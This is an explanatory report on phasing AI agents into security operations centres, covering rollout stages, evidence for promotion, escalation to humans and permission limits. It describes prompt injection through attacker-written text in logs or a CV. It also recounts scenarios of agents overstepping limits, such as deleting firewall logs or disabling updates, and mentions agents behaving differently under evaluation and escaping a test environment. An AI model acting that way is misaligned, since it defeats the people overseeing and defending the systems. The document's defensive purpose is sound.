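# Staged guardrails for AI in enterprise security: review, escalation and human oversight

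## What does AI do in a company's security work, and why does it need guardrails?

Medium-sized and large companies, public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure commonly run a security operations centre (SOC), or pay an outside firm to run one. This team watches the organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its staff work through alerts, which are automatic notices of possible attacks. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Triage means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs more work or must be escalated, which means passing it to someone with more authority.

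Companies have used AI in security work for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 research records from 2015 to 2026 and sorts the uses into filtering alerts, triaging them, correlating related ones, and supporting analysts with generative AI. The newest tools are AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan steps and use software tools to carry them out. An agent can look up who owns an account, read its recent activity and lock it, without a person choosing the steps. A guardrail is a technical limit or an organisational rule that restricts what an AI tool may decide or do.

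### One suspicious login, from detection to report

In *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani divide the centers' work into detection, analysis and response. Junior (tier 1) analysts triage alerts and pass harder cases to tier 2 for investigation. An invented but ordinary case shows where AI tools fit into this work. An employee of a German manufacturer logs in from Hamburg at 9:02, and the same account logs in from São Paulo at 9:40. Security staff call this an "impossible traveller" alert because nobody can travel that far in 38 minutes. The employee may have switched on a VPN, a service that routes her traffic through another country, or someone in Brazil may have her password.

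A company could handle the case with a fixed script, which follows steps an engineer wrote beforehand. It could use an AI assistant, which reads, summarises and recommends but leaves every decision to a person. Or it could use an AI agent, which picks its own steps and carries them out.

Security alerts usually come from fixed rules. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from across the company and raises an alert when, for example, two logins to the same account are too far apart for the time between them. An AI assistant can help an engineer write that rule. An agent could in principle read the logs and raise alarms on its own judgement. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations centre (SOC) practitioners at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. About half could imagine this, but they had doubts. "You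 cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. A SOC that collects millions of log entries a day would also need enormous computing power to put them all through a language model.

At triage, a script might compare the São Paulo address with a list of the company's VPN servers, close the alert if it finds a match and send everything else to an analyst. An assistant could add that earlier alerts of this type on the same account were all harmless, and suggest a verdict for the analyst to accept or reject. An agent decides what to look up and then closes or escalates the alert. Some companies have already moved partway towards using agents. The security chief of a firm with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that it uses a language-model application to triage this type of alert. The main concern is that a tool will close an alert it should have escalated. Tsegai,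 Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack that the tool wrongly dismissed can continue unseen.

Suppose the alert isn't dismissed during triage. The analyst now wants to know which files the account opened after 9:40, whether it began forwarding mail, and whether other accounts have logged in from the same address. A script runs the same searches in the same order every time, whereas an AI assistant translates the analyst's plain-English question into the SIEM's query language. Some practitioners praised the query-writing tools that come with vendors' products, while others found that general-purpose chatbots frequently got the queries wrong.

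An agent chooses each search based on the last result. This gives it an advantage over a script, but it also chooses when to stop searching, which is a weakness. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when their searches returned nothing, and each of the five standard designs missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. The tests used an older model (GPT-4.1) and replayed a single attack scenario.

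If someone has stolen an account's password, the company needs to lock the account and end its open sessions. Many security operations centers (SOCs) have software that does this by running predefined playbooks, which lock an account when certain conditions hold. An AI assistant would recommend the lock and leave the analyst to carry it out. An agent could lock the account itself, under one of two arrangements. A human in the loop must approve the action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can stop or reverse the action.

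Practitioners disagree about how much to automate. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that delay is more dangerous than a mistaken action, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky altogether. The first view is persuasive for one employee's account, but much less so for a critical server or a business partner's domain, where a mistaken block disrupts the business, according to a SOC manager in the same study.

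The last step is writing the report. A script can fill a template with times and account names. An assistant drafts the description of events for the analyst to correct, and an agent could write the report, send it and close the case. Practitioners were most comfortable with automating this step, and rated report writing high for both impact and feasibility. One engineer, whose SOC was still testing automatic report text when interviewed, later told the researchers that it had gone into production.

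### Why companies want the help

Companies use AI in security work mainly because they receive more alerts than their staff can investigate. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a 2026 Ponemon Institute study in which the average organisation generates 4,330 alerts a day and has seven people to deal with them, who investigate 37%. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day, each taking ten minutes, would need nearly 94 analysts working full days without a break. Vendors of AI security products paid for both pieces of work, so the figures should be treated with some caution. The SANS calculation also assumes that a person must look at every alert separately, when older software already groups or filters many of them, but 94 is still far more than the average team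 of seven.

Most of that effort is spent on alerts that reveal no threat. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025), Lemon reports that false positives remain the leading operational burden. Better rules can only partly solve this, because many alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate at that company. AI can also raise false alarms. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the firm's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look just like data theft to anyone who does not know the backup schedule.

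People who face too many such alerts investigate only some of them. This is called alert fatigue. According to *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), it causes staff to leave and makes a SOC more likely to miss a real incident.

Attackers have also become faster. CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to another, an interval known as breakout time. That average was 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest intruder took 27 seconds. At the average speed, whoever logged in from São Paulo at 9:40 would reach a second machine at 10:09, before an analyst who picks up the alert after lunch could prevent it.

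These pressures have led SOCs to adopt AI tools before settling how to use them. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of the 444 respondents reported that their SOC uses AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) found that 42% of SOCs were using such tools "out of the box", with no customisation.

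### Two kinds of error and two kinds of guardrail

A tool that sorts alerts can make two kinds of error. It can judge a real attack harmless (a missed attack, or false negative) or judge harmless activity to be an attack (a false alarm, or false positive). A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of each it made. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 was right about 34 of 35 alerts, or 97.1%. It cleared all 30 harmless alerts but also cleared one of the five attacks. Five attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate reliably, but the example shows that a buyer can learn little from accuracy alone, since a tool that called every alert harmless would have scored 86%.

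Until recently, SOC staff complained mostly about false alarms. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," a security chief told Thurner and colleagues, and most of the practitioners wanted AI tools to err on the side of false alarms. But every extra false alarm goes back to the analysts whose overload was the reason for buying the tool.

Guardrails against these errors can be technical or organisational. Technical guardrails are limits in the software, such as the permissions on the agent's own account or a list of actions it cannot take. For example, a prototype triage agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) could read data and decide whether to escalate or close an alert, but a governance layer kept it to read-only actions and logged every decision. The agent caught more attacks than a rule-based script did, but the test used only six synthetic alerts, too few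 to show much. Organisational guardrails are rules about who reviews the tool's decisions, who must approve an action, and which named person, the accountable owner, answers for what the tool does.

Permission limits and human review both work poorly on their own. A permission limit holds whatever text the model produces, but it applies equally to sensible and foolish locks. A reviewer can tell them apart, but only for as long as the reviewing continues. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that when the tool works well, someone skips a check, then skips it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Human approval is therefore safest when a rule requires an analyst to agree and a technical block stays in place until the analyst does.

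### The joint guidance of May 2026

The fullest official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. Six government bodies wrote it: the directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it mainly covers agents built on language models, whatever work the agents do. The agencies tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to give agents more freedom in phases.

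Read strictly, the limit to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would exclude much SOC work, where the data are sensitive and a mistaken lockout can halt a business. The Australian Signals Directorate is more encouraging in its own guide from the same month, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*. It foresees AI automating triage and running several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed, provided that people oversee high-impact decisions and any autonomous action is narrow, pre-approved and reversible. Locking one employee's account could meet those conditions, but wiping a server could not.

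The six agencies sort the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They give a scenario for each, but only the behaviour scenario involves a security task, so the other SOC examples below are adaptations.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. The agencies describe a procurement agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges and approves payments. A triage agent with full administrator rights would be open to the same abuse. It needs to lock accounts, but an attacker who controlled it could also create new ones, and this activity would appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent.

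Design and configuration risks come from how engineers set up the system. One fault the agencies highlight is checking permissions once, at start-up, instead of at each action. If a SOC withdrew its agent's permission to isolate servers after start-up, an agent relying on the initial check could keep isolating them.

To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies describe a hypothetical update agent with broad write access, which it needs to install patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Firewall logs record traffic into and out of the network, so investigators would want them to trace the insider. The agent deletes them without malfunctioning, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group. Behaviour can also go wrong without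 an attacker. For example, an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they force restarts.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, where one agent relies on another's mistake as evidence. A lookup agent might wrongly label the São Paulo address as a company VPN server. The triage agent then closes the alert, and the reporting agent records the login as verified and harmless. If the login turns out to have started a breach, the company also has an accountability problem. The decision is spread over three agents with separate logs, so it may be hard to establish which component or design choice caused the error.

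The categories overlap a good deal. Tighter permissions would have saved the firewall logs, whatever the insider typed.

### Why security is a special case

All of this applies to any agent with access to company systems, but security agents have an extra difficulty because attackers write much of what they read. An outsider can choose the words in a phishing email, the name of a file, and even the description that a browser sends when it connects. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants text in data that an AI system reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiting software to approve it for interview. The intruder in São Paulo might write in the browser description that the login is an authorised test and that the alert should be closed.

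*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains that prompt injection has no clean fix because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted system that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Detection and training can lower the risk but not remove it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, an NCSC expert said that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations where attackers had already injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools, though these were not necessarily SOC tools.

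A security tool also needs wide access. To judge the login from São Paulo, it needs access to login records, mail settings and file activity, and to respond, it needs control over accounts and machines. It is still right to limit the tool to the permissions it needs, but it needs many. Practitioners in the study by Thurner and colleagues saw such tools as highly privileged targets themselves. One practitioner, who tests their employer's defences, had found a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that gave access to the salary data of all employees.

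Doing nothing can also cause harm. The agencies advise that an agent in doubt should stop and pass the matter to a person. This is nearly always safe for a procurement agent, since a late payment is a nuisance. In a SOC, the case joins a queue that analysts already cannot clear, and an intruder may be active in the meantime. A guardrail that holds back a lock on the Hamburg employee's account causes the same delay whether the lock is right or wrong, and the damage from delaying a correct lock depends on how soon someone reviews the case.

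## How is a rollout divided into stages, and what moves a tool to the next one?

A company can give a new AI tool in its SOC very little authority at first, check its work, and decide later whether the tool may lock accounts by itself. It can also take back authority it has granted. Each period with a fixed set of permissions and a fixed degree of human supervision is a stage. Promotion moves a tool to a stage with more independence, and demotion moves it back.

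The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies call a staged rollout "progressive deployment" in their joint guidance of May 2026, and researchers and vendors have proposed similar schemes. These groups mostly agree on the order of the stages but not on the number, and few say how much evidence a tool needs before it moves to the next one.

### Six stages, from old alerts to independent action

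The agencies leave each organisation to define its own stages. Combining the steps in the published schemes gives six stages. There is no agreed standard for who should sign, so the signatories are a reasonable default.

| Stage | What the tool may do | What people do | Review before the tool enters | Who signs | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests on past cases | Read copies of old alerts, with no live connection | Compare its verdicts with the known outcomes | Privacy and access check | SOC manager | A serious failure ends the trial |
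| 2. Shadow mode | Read live alerts; nobody on shift sees its output | Triage as before, while a reviewer compares the verdicts | Results on past incidents, for each type of attack | SOC manager | Misses on attack types that it caught in tests |
| 3. Read-only advice | Show analysts a verdict and the evidence for it | Decide every case | Missed attacks and false alarms in shadow mode | SOC manager and accountable owner | Analysts overrule it more often, or a log source changes |
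| 4. Action after approval | Prepare an action and carry it out once an analyst agrees | Approve or reject each action | Record of accepted and rejected advice; a test of the undo procedure | Accountable owner and the owner of the affected systems | An action outside its permission, or a harmful one that an analyst approved |
| 5. Independent action on a short list | Take listed, reversible steps, up to an hourly limit | Watch, stop and reverse | Share of proposed actions that were wrong, for each task | Security chief and the owner of the affected systems | Wrong actions above the agreed rate, or a failed reversal |
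| 6. Wider independence | Take more kinds of action, or act on more systems | Set the rules, handle exceptions and check samples | A new review for each added task | Security chief, and senior management for critical systems | As in stage 5; a general rise in failures sends every task back to advice |

A rollout starts with old alerts because mistakes on them do no damage. Engineers might give the tool two years of impossible-traveller alerts, including the few caused by stolen passwords, and count how many of those few it dismisses. Even this stage needs a check beforehand, because a tool with read-only access can still expose sensitive data, run up cloud costs with broad searches, or mislead an analyst (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026). Their paper, *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, proposes that an engineering review board decide on each promotion. A small firm may have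 nobody to put on a board, but it can at least make sure that neither the vendor nor the engineer who ran the pilot signs off alone.

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data but its output affects nothing. The analyst who picks up the Hamburg employee's alert decides without seeing the tool's verdict, and a reviewer later compares the two. The tool can also record what it would have done, and the prototype in *AgentSOC* (2026) has a dry-run mode with full audit logs for this purpose. This is the last stage at which agreement between analyst and tool is good evidence, because once the tool gives advice, the analyst sees its answer before deciding and may agree because of it.

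Actions that need approval take more preparation than adding an "approve" button. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, lists preconditions, a preview, the approval itself, postconditions and a means of rollback. For the login from São Paulo, a precondition for locking the account might be that it belongs to an ordinary employee and does not run a server. The preview would show which sessions the lock will end. The postcondition would be a check that the account is locked, and the rollback would restore the employee's access if she was using a VPN.

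The fifth stage removes the wait for approval, but only for the steps on the list. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a second agent checks the evidence before the system takes a reversible containment step, and a human operator always makes the final decision on irreversible changes to the network. The second agent offers less protection if it reads the same attacker-written text as the first and is also misled by it.

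A SOC has good reason not to adopt the most independent systems that researchers describe. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) sets out five levels for agents that repair network equipment, and at the highest level an agent refines its own procedures. A SOC that allowed this would be running procedures it had not reviewed.

Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, also gives unusually detailed rules for moving between levels. To move up, an agent must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: how many incidents it resolves correctly, how fast it resolves them, how often it acts wrongly or needlessly, how often the system rolls back its actions, and how often people override it. If failures in one category of incident pass a threshold, the agent automatically drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across categories, the whole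 system can automatically fall back to giving advice. Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help and makes unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases. He does not publish the thresholds or the number of incidents, so another company could not copy the rules exactly or judge how strict they are.

A SOC could adopt the demotion rules almost unchanged, but the promotion rules suit it poorly. A health check after a router repair shows whether traffic is flowing again, but when a triage agent closes a real attack as harmless, the alert counts as resolved. An agent that dismissed every alert would score very well on four of Malik's five measures, because it would be fast, take no wrong actions, need no rollbacks and give busy analysts little to override. A SOC therefore has to look for missed attacks before each promotion, and a person should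 approve the promotion even where demotion is automatic.

Demotion also returns work to analysts who were overloaded before the tool arrived, and a manager who can't staff that work will be slow to demote the tool. The SOC needs a plan for staffing it before promoting the tool.

### The evidence behind three published schemes

The joint guidance explains why a rollout should start small, but it cites no data. It says an agent's risk depends heavily on its permissions and the actions it can take, so organisations should restrict both until operators understand the agent's limitations. Continuous evaluation then determines when to expand the agent's scope and when to roll it back. The guidance doesn't specify a number of phases or a threshold for moving between them. The basic argument doesn't need an experiment, since a tool that can only read cannot lock the wrong account. But it doesn't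 help a SOC manager decide whether shadow mode should last two weeks or a year.

*Crawl, Walk, Run* (kfriedemann, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, divides AI adoption into three phases. In the Crawl phase, analysts use an approved chatbot for research and drafting. In the Walk phase, a language model performs one step in a fixed workflow, such as summarising an alert, and people check the output. In the Run phase, agents investigate and act with autonomy that they have "earned". Microsoft sells products for all three phases, so it has a commercial interest in readers moving on to agents, although the post also names competitors' tools and warns against rushing.

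The criteria for leaving Crawl are mostly about use. Analysts should be working with the chatbot every day, adoption should be growing, and the SOC should have a usage policy and baseline figures for comparison. None of these criteria test whether the chatbot's answers are correct. The criteria for leaving Walk are stricter and include measured accuracy, tested guardrails and audited controls.

kfriedemann cites a good deal of research, including Microsoft trials in which analysts with AI assistants finished triage tasks 22–26% faster, and a study in which models extracted threat indicators from reports with 92–99% precision. These results suggest that the tools can be useful for particular tasks. They do not test the claim that "skip a phase and the risk compounds", which would require a comparison between SOCs that went through the phases and SOCs that skipped one.

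The third scheme comes from university and government researchers in Australia. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define five levels, from manual work (Level 0) through decision support, action with approval and conditional autonomy to full autonomy (Level 4). They borrowed the idea from the car industry's levels of driving automation. They also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

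A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the tool, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The two λ values are weights. Trust combines the tool's explanations, its past performance and its uncertainty. Human involvement is 1 − A.

The formula reduces autonomy as risk rises and increases it as the tool builds a good record, but it gives unsafe results when trust is very high or very low. If trust reaches 1, the second term becomes zero and A is 1 for every task, including wiping a server. If trust is 0, a simple task with low risk (0.2 for each, with both weights at one half) still scores 0.8, which is Level 3, so a tool that nobody has any reason to trust could act by itself. Trust can also rise because the tool explains itself well, even if it has not become more accurate. A SOC would do better to set a fixed limit on autonomy for each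 kind of action and let evidence raise or lower the tool's autonomy only within that limit.

Unlike the other two schemes, the one from Mohsin and colleagues comes with a trial. They put CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models, into simulated SOC operations. Teams of 10 defenders protected a model of a seaport with 55 virtual machines against 4 attackers, who targeted depth sensors, an iron ore conveyor belt and a driverless train. Analysts checked everything at first and gave CyberAlly more freedom as it proved accurate. False alarms fell from 70% to 35%, investigations from three hours to one, and response times from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts had to reverse some blocks that CyberAlly should not have made.

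This is encouraging but weak evidence for the order of the stages. The researchers describe no comparison group that started at a higher level or worked without CyberAlly, and the defenders were still learning how to work with it. They report no miss rate. They also describe CyberAlly's autonomy inconsistently, as Level 2 in one place and as reaching Level 3 for low-risk tasks in another, so it isn't clear which stage produced the gains. A war game also contains far more attacks per alert than normal SOC work, which makes it easier for analysts to see whether they can trust a tool.

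### How many attacks a tool must catch

A tool that misses no attacks during a month in shadow mode may have faced very few. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of real attacks in the test, and a SOC can use simple statistics to work out how many it needs.

Suppose the tool misses a share p of all attacks. The chance that it catches n attacks in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

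p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a tool that has caught 30 attacks without a miss could still have a true miss rate as high as 10%. It has to catch about 300 in a row to bring that bound down to 1%.

If 1 alert in 200 is a real attack, a live SOC needs 60,000 alerts to encounter 300 attacks. That takes 60 days at 1,000 alerts a day. The average organisation in the Ponemon study, with 4,330 alerts a day, would need about two weeks, and a smaller company with 100 a day would need 600 days.

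Those periods assume the tool misses no attacks. With one miss, the SOC needs about 475 attacks for the same bound, or 95 days at 1,000 alerts a day. With two, it needs about 630, or 126 days. The SOC should set the length of the test in advance, because extending it until the result looks good biases the result in the tool's favor. A 1% miss rate is also not an especially strict limit, since at five real attacks a day it allows about 18 missed attacks a year.

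Vendors tend to recommend a period of time instead of a number of attacks. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos says the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. For the SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, that period would include 450 to 900 attacks, enough to bring the bound on the miss rate below 1%. For the company with 100 alerts a day, it would include only 45 to 90. Even if the tool missed none of those, it could still have a miss rate of about 7% after 90 days or 3% after 180.

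The calculation also depends on the SOC knowing which alerts were attacks. In shadow mode it learns this from analysts, who in the average organisation investigate only 37% of alerts and misjudge some of those. If the tool and the analyst both dismiss an attack, the SOC records it as a harmless alert on which they agreed.

Testing a tool on past incidents is faster than waiting for new ones, because the SOC already has the records and knows how each incident ended. A company with records of 200 confirmed attacks can run the tool on all of them in an afternoon. But these records include only attacks that somebody caught, so they leave out the kind the SOC misses. They also reflect past attackers and an older version of the network. Some records even contain the answer, for example when an analyst's later note about a stolen password is still attached to the account.

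With planted test cases, testers know the right answer in advance. They stage an attack, or insert the traces of one into live data, and see whether the tool catches it. Planting five a day would double the number of attacks in the example and cut the wait from 60 days to 30. But testers can plant only attacks they have thought of, and testing 300 variations on one phishing email reveals little about how the tool would handle a dishonest employee. The tests by Tsegai and colleagues, which replayed a single scenario, have this weakness. Planted attacks may also lack the background noise of real ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

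For these reasons, De La Cruz and colleagues keep evidence from replayed incidents, staged attacks, shadow mode and production separate. If a tool has caught 250 planted attacks and 50 real ones, the results should not be combined into a single test of 300. The bound is 1.2% for planted attacks and 6% for real ones, and whoever approves the promotion should see both numbers.

### Permission for a task, not for a product

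A single product may triage phishing emails, investigate odd logins, lock accounts and isolate servers. One level of autonomy would not suit all these tasks, because the product will not be equally good at all of them and mistakes are much worse in some than in others. Mohsin and colleagues give a high autonomy score (0.8 to 1.0) to blocking an address already known to be malicious, a middling one (0.4 to 0.7) to sorting phishing emails, and a low one (0.1 to 0.3) to investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

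Some SOCs already promote tools this way. According to Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), a promotional piece for the AI security vendor Exaforce, most teams begin with an assistant that recommends actions for an analyst to approve, then let it act by itself on the types of alert where it has a good record. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends a written contract for each level of autonomy that lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must have, the checks it must pass, its logging and audit duties, and the criteria for success. A SOC could write one for each task. The contract for the account lock would name the alert types that can trigger a lock, exclude administrators, and limit the number of locks per hour.

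Granting permission separately for each task leaves less evidence for each one. If impossible-traveller alerts make up 2% of the 1,000 a day, the SOC gets 20 of them a day and, at the same attack rate, one real attack every ten days. Collecting 300 real attacks would take more than eight years. The SOC can plant test cases, accept a looser bound, or group tasks that need the same skill, but it is unlikely to get strong statistical evidence from live traffic for every rare type of alert.

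Evidence builds up faster for some permissions than for others. Before a tool may lock accounts by itself, the SOC mainly needs to know how often it proposes a wrong lock, and analysts already check every proposal in stage 4. If the tool proposes three locks a day across all types of alert, it makes 150 proposals in 50 days. If all 150 are correct, the upper bound on its rate of wrong locks is 2%. Locks it fails to propose matter less at this point, as long as analysts still see the alerts.

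A SOC may be able to collect enough evidence to let a tool lock ordinary accounts well before it has enough to let the tool close alerts unseen. An employee who is wrongly locked out calls the help desk within minutes, but nobody calls about a wrongly closed alert. The error to worry about when closing alerts is a missed attack, which is rare, hard to notice and slow to count. Closing alerts looks like the milder permission because it changes nothing on the network. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel, counts closing obvious false positives among the routine help that AI can give.

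### Why a change reopens the review

A tool earns promotion on its record with a specific model, set of tools, data and network. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* treats promotion as a reversible decision about operations, "not a permanent property of a model". The tool should lose its promotion if the evidence, the interfaces or the conditions of use change materially. It should return to shadow mode if unsupported actions increase or the data it receives changes.

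A new model may be better on average but still miss attacks that the old one caught, and the average will hide this. A new tool changes the damage a mistake can do, since an agent that could only lock accounts may now be able to reset passwords. A new data source can change the agent's judgement and gives attackers another place to plant instructions. If the SOC connects the triage agent to the help desk's ticket system, anyone who can open a ticket can write text that the agent will read. Losing a data source matters just as much. Without an up-to-date list of the company's VPN servers, the agent may start to lock out every employee who travels.

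If the rule were applied rigidly and a vendor replaced its model every two months, the 60-day count would restart just as it finished, and the tool would never be promoted. The survey suggests repeating the tests on past cases and then running a canary, a trial on a small part of the live work, before restoring the earlier permissions. The tests on past cases quickly show whether the new model has lost an ability, but they can't show how it handles a new kind of attack. A buyer can also ask the vendor to announce changes in advance and keep the old model running until the tests are complete. A staged rollout doesn't work if the vendor swaps models without telling its customers, because the SOC won't know that the model it promoted has been replaced.

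Some changes to what a normal login looks like come from the company itself, such as a merger, a move to a new cloud provider or a new office in Brazil.

### The dispute over low-risk tasks

The six agencies limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks because standards and evaluation methods are still immature. Until that changes, they want organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Many people who build or sell security tools think this is too cautious. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for AI that detects and removes threats at machine speed. Slankamenac argues that early detection achieves very little if the response has to wait for human approval. In research, *PocketAgents* (2026) also starts from the problem that attackers can move faster than manual triage, and identifies the hard part as deciding which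 suspicious behaviour an agent may safely act on.

The alert for the São Paulo login comes at 9:40, and an intruder of average speed reaches a second machine at 10:09. If an agent investigates for five minutes and an analyst approves the lock within the next ten, the account is locked by 9:55, which is soon enough. Approval comes too late only if the analyst takes 24 minutes or more after the agent finishes. That will happen at night, at weekends and whenever the queue is long, which for many SOCs is most of the time. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's figures needed only 27 seconds, so only a fixed rule that blocks at once would have a chance of stopping them. An agent that spends five minutes reading logs would be too late even if it didn't need approval.

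Speed is therefore a good reason to approve a few containment steps in advance, perhaps only for the hours when no analyst is on duty, but a much weaker reason to give a tool broad independence. The reported gains are also inconclusive. Help Net Security describes an Exaforce customer that cut its average investigation time by 95%, but a SOC can speed up investigations and still require approval for every action. In the CyberAlly exercises, response times fell to 90 minutes, which is still three times as long as the average intruder needs.

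Slankamenac suggests that a company letting an agent act without approval might accept that 1–2% of the agent's actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. This limit is very demanding when attacks are rare. Take 1,000 alerts a day with five real attacks, and suppose the agent acts correctly on all five. To keep mistakes to 2% of its actions, it can act on a harmless alert only about once every ten days, or on roughly one in 10,000 harmless alerts. An agent that acted wrongly on just 1% of harmless alerts would lock out ten innocent employees a day, twice the number of real attacks. Acting without approval is therefore realistic only for types of alert where the evidence is strong and a large share are real attacks, such as a machine contacting an address known to belong to a criminal group.

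Slankamenac and the agencies are closer than their slogans suggest. Slankamenac wants agents to act alone where the impact is small and easy to undo, such as isolating one laptop. He would require approval for many actions that reach further or change who has access to what, and forbid some entirely. The agencies also want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In a statement of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with "clearly defined, lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It issued this milder wording in response to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, so it had not simply become less worried about agents.

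Not all vendors favour giving agents more freedom. Even in the most advanced phase of Microsoft's scheme, kfriedemann requires an analyst's approval before an agent isolates a machine or disables an account. Slankamenac would let the agent isolate a laptop without approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) gives another reason to relax approval, which is that companies will soon run thousands of agents. That may justify not reviewing every log search, but having more agents does not make any one of them safer to trust with a server.

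The agencies' advice is a sound starting rule, but as a permanent limit it would exclude too much of a SOC's work. A SOC that goes beyond it should expect attackers to exploit the agent's speed. Someone who learns that the agent locks any account with an impossible login could try to produce such logins for 500 employees on a Monday morning, and the agent would lock those employees out of the company's systems. An hourly limit on locks would stop this after the first few, but it would also leave some genuine intruders for an analyst to deal with.

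## Which decisions must go to a person, and how do they get there?

Most guardrails that stop an agent leave the case to an analyst. A SOC therefore has to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval and what the agent should do while it waits.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give three rules for sending decisions to a person in their joint guidance. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. High-impact actions wait until a person approves them. An uncertain agent stops and escalates the case to a human reviewer.

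A planted sentence might lead an agent to classify a server shutdown as less than high-impact, so the check belongs outside the language model. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which expire after a single task. If only an analyst's approval can create the credential for the payment server, the agent cannot shut the server down alone. A large company can build this check once for all its agents. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails*, which reports interviews with 48 leaders at 28 organisations, describes a shared platform that logs what agents do, controls their access and escalates decisions for human review.

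### Sorting actions by the harm a mistake would do

The agencies give impact, likelihood and reversibility as the three criteria for classifying actions. They also name system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records as actions that need a checkpoint, and leave each organisation to classify the rest.

Impact depends on who has to stop working if the action is a mistake. The likelihood of a mistake differs from tool to tool, so a SOC has to measure it for the tools it uses. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, for example, advanced models triaged alerts better than weaker ones on both datasets tested. Reversibility is partly technical, but it also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake and whether the damage ends when the SOC undoes the action.

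The ratings below are judgements that each SOC would need to adjust.

| Action | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Can the SOC undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | A real attack continues unseen | Varies by alert type; higher when searches find nothing | Yes, if someone notices | The agent, for alert types where it has a measured record; otherwise an analyst |
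| Block an address | Small for a known criminal server, large for a business partner | Low if a trusted list names the address | Within minutes | The agent, for listed addresses; otherwise an analyst |
| Isolate a laptop | One employee cannot work | Moderate | Within minutes | The agent, which then informs an analyst |
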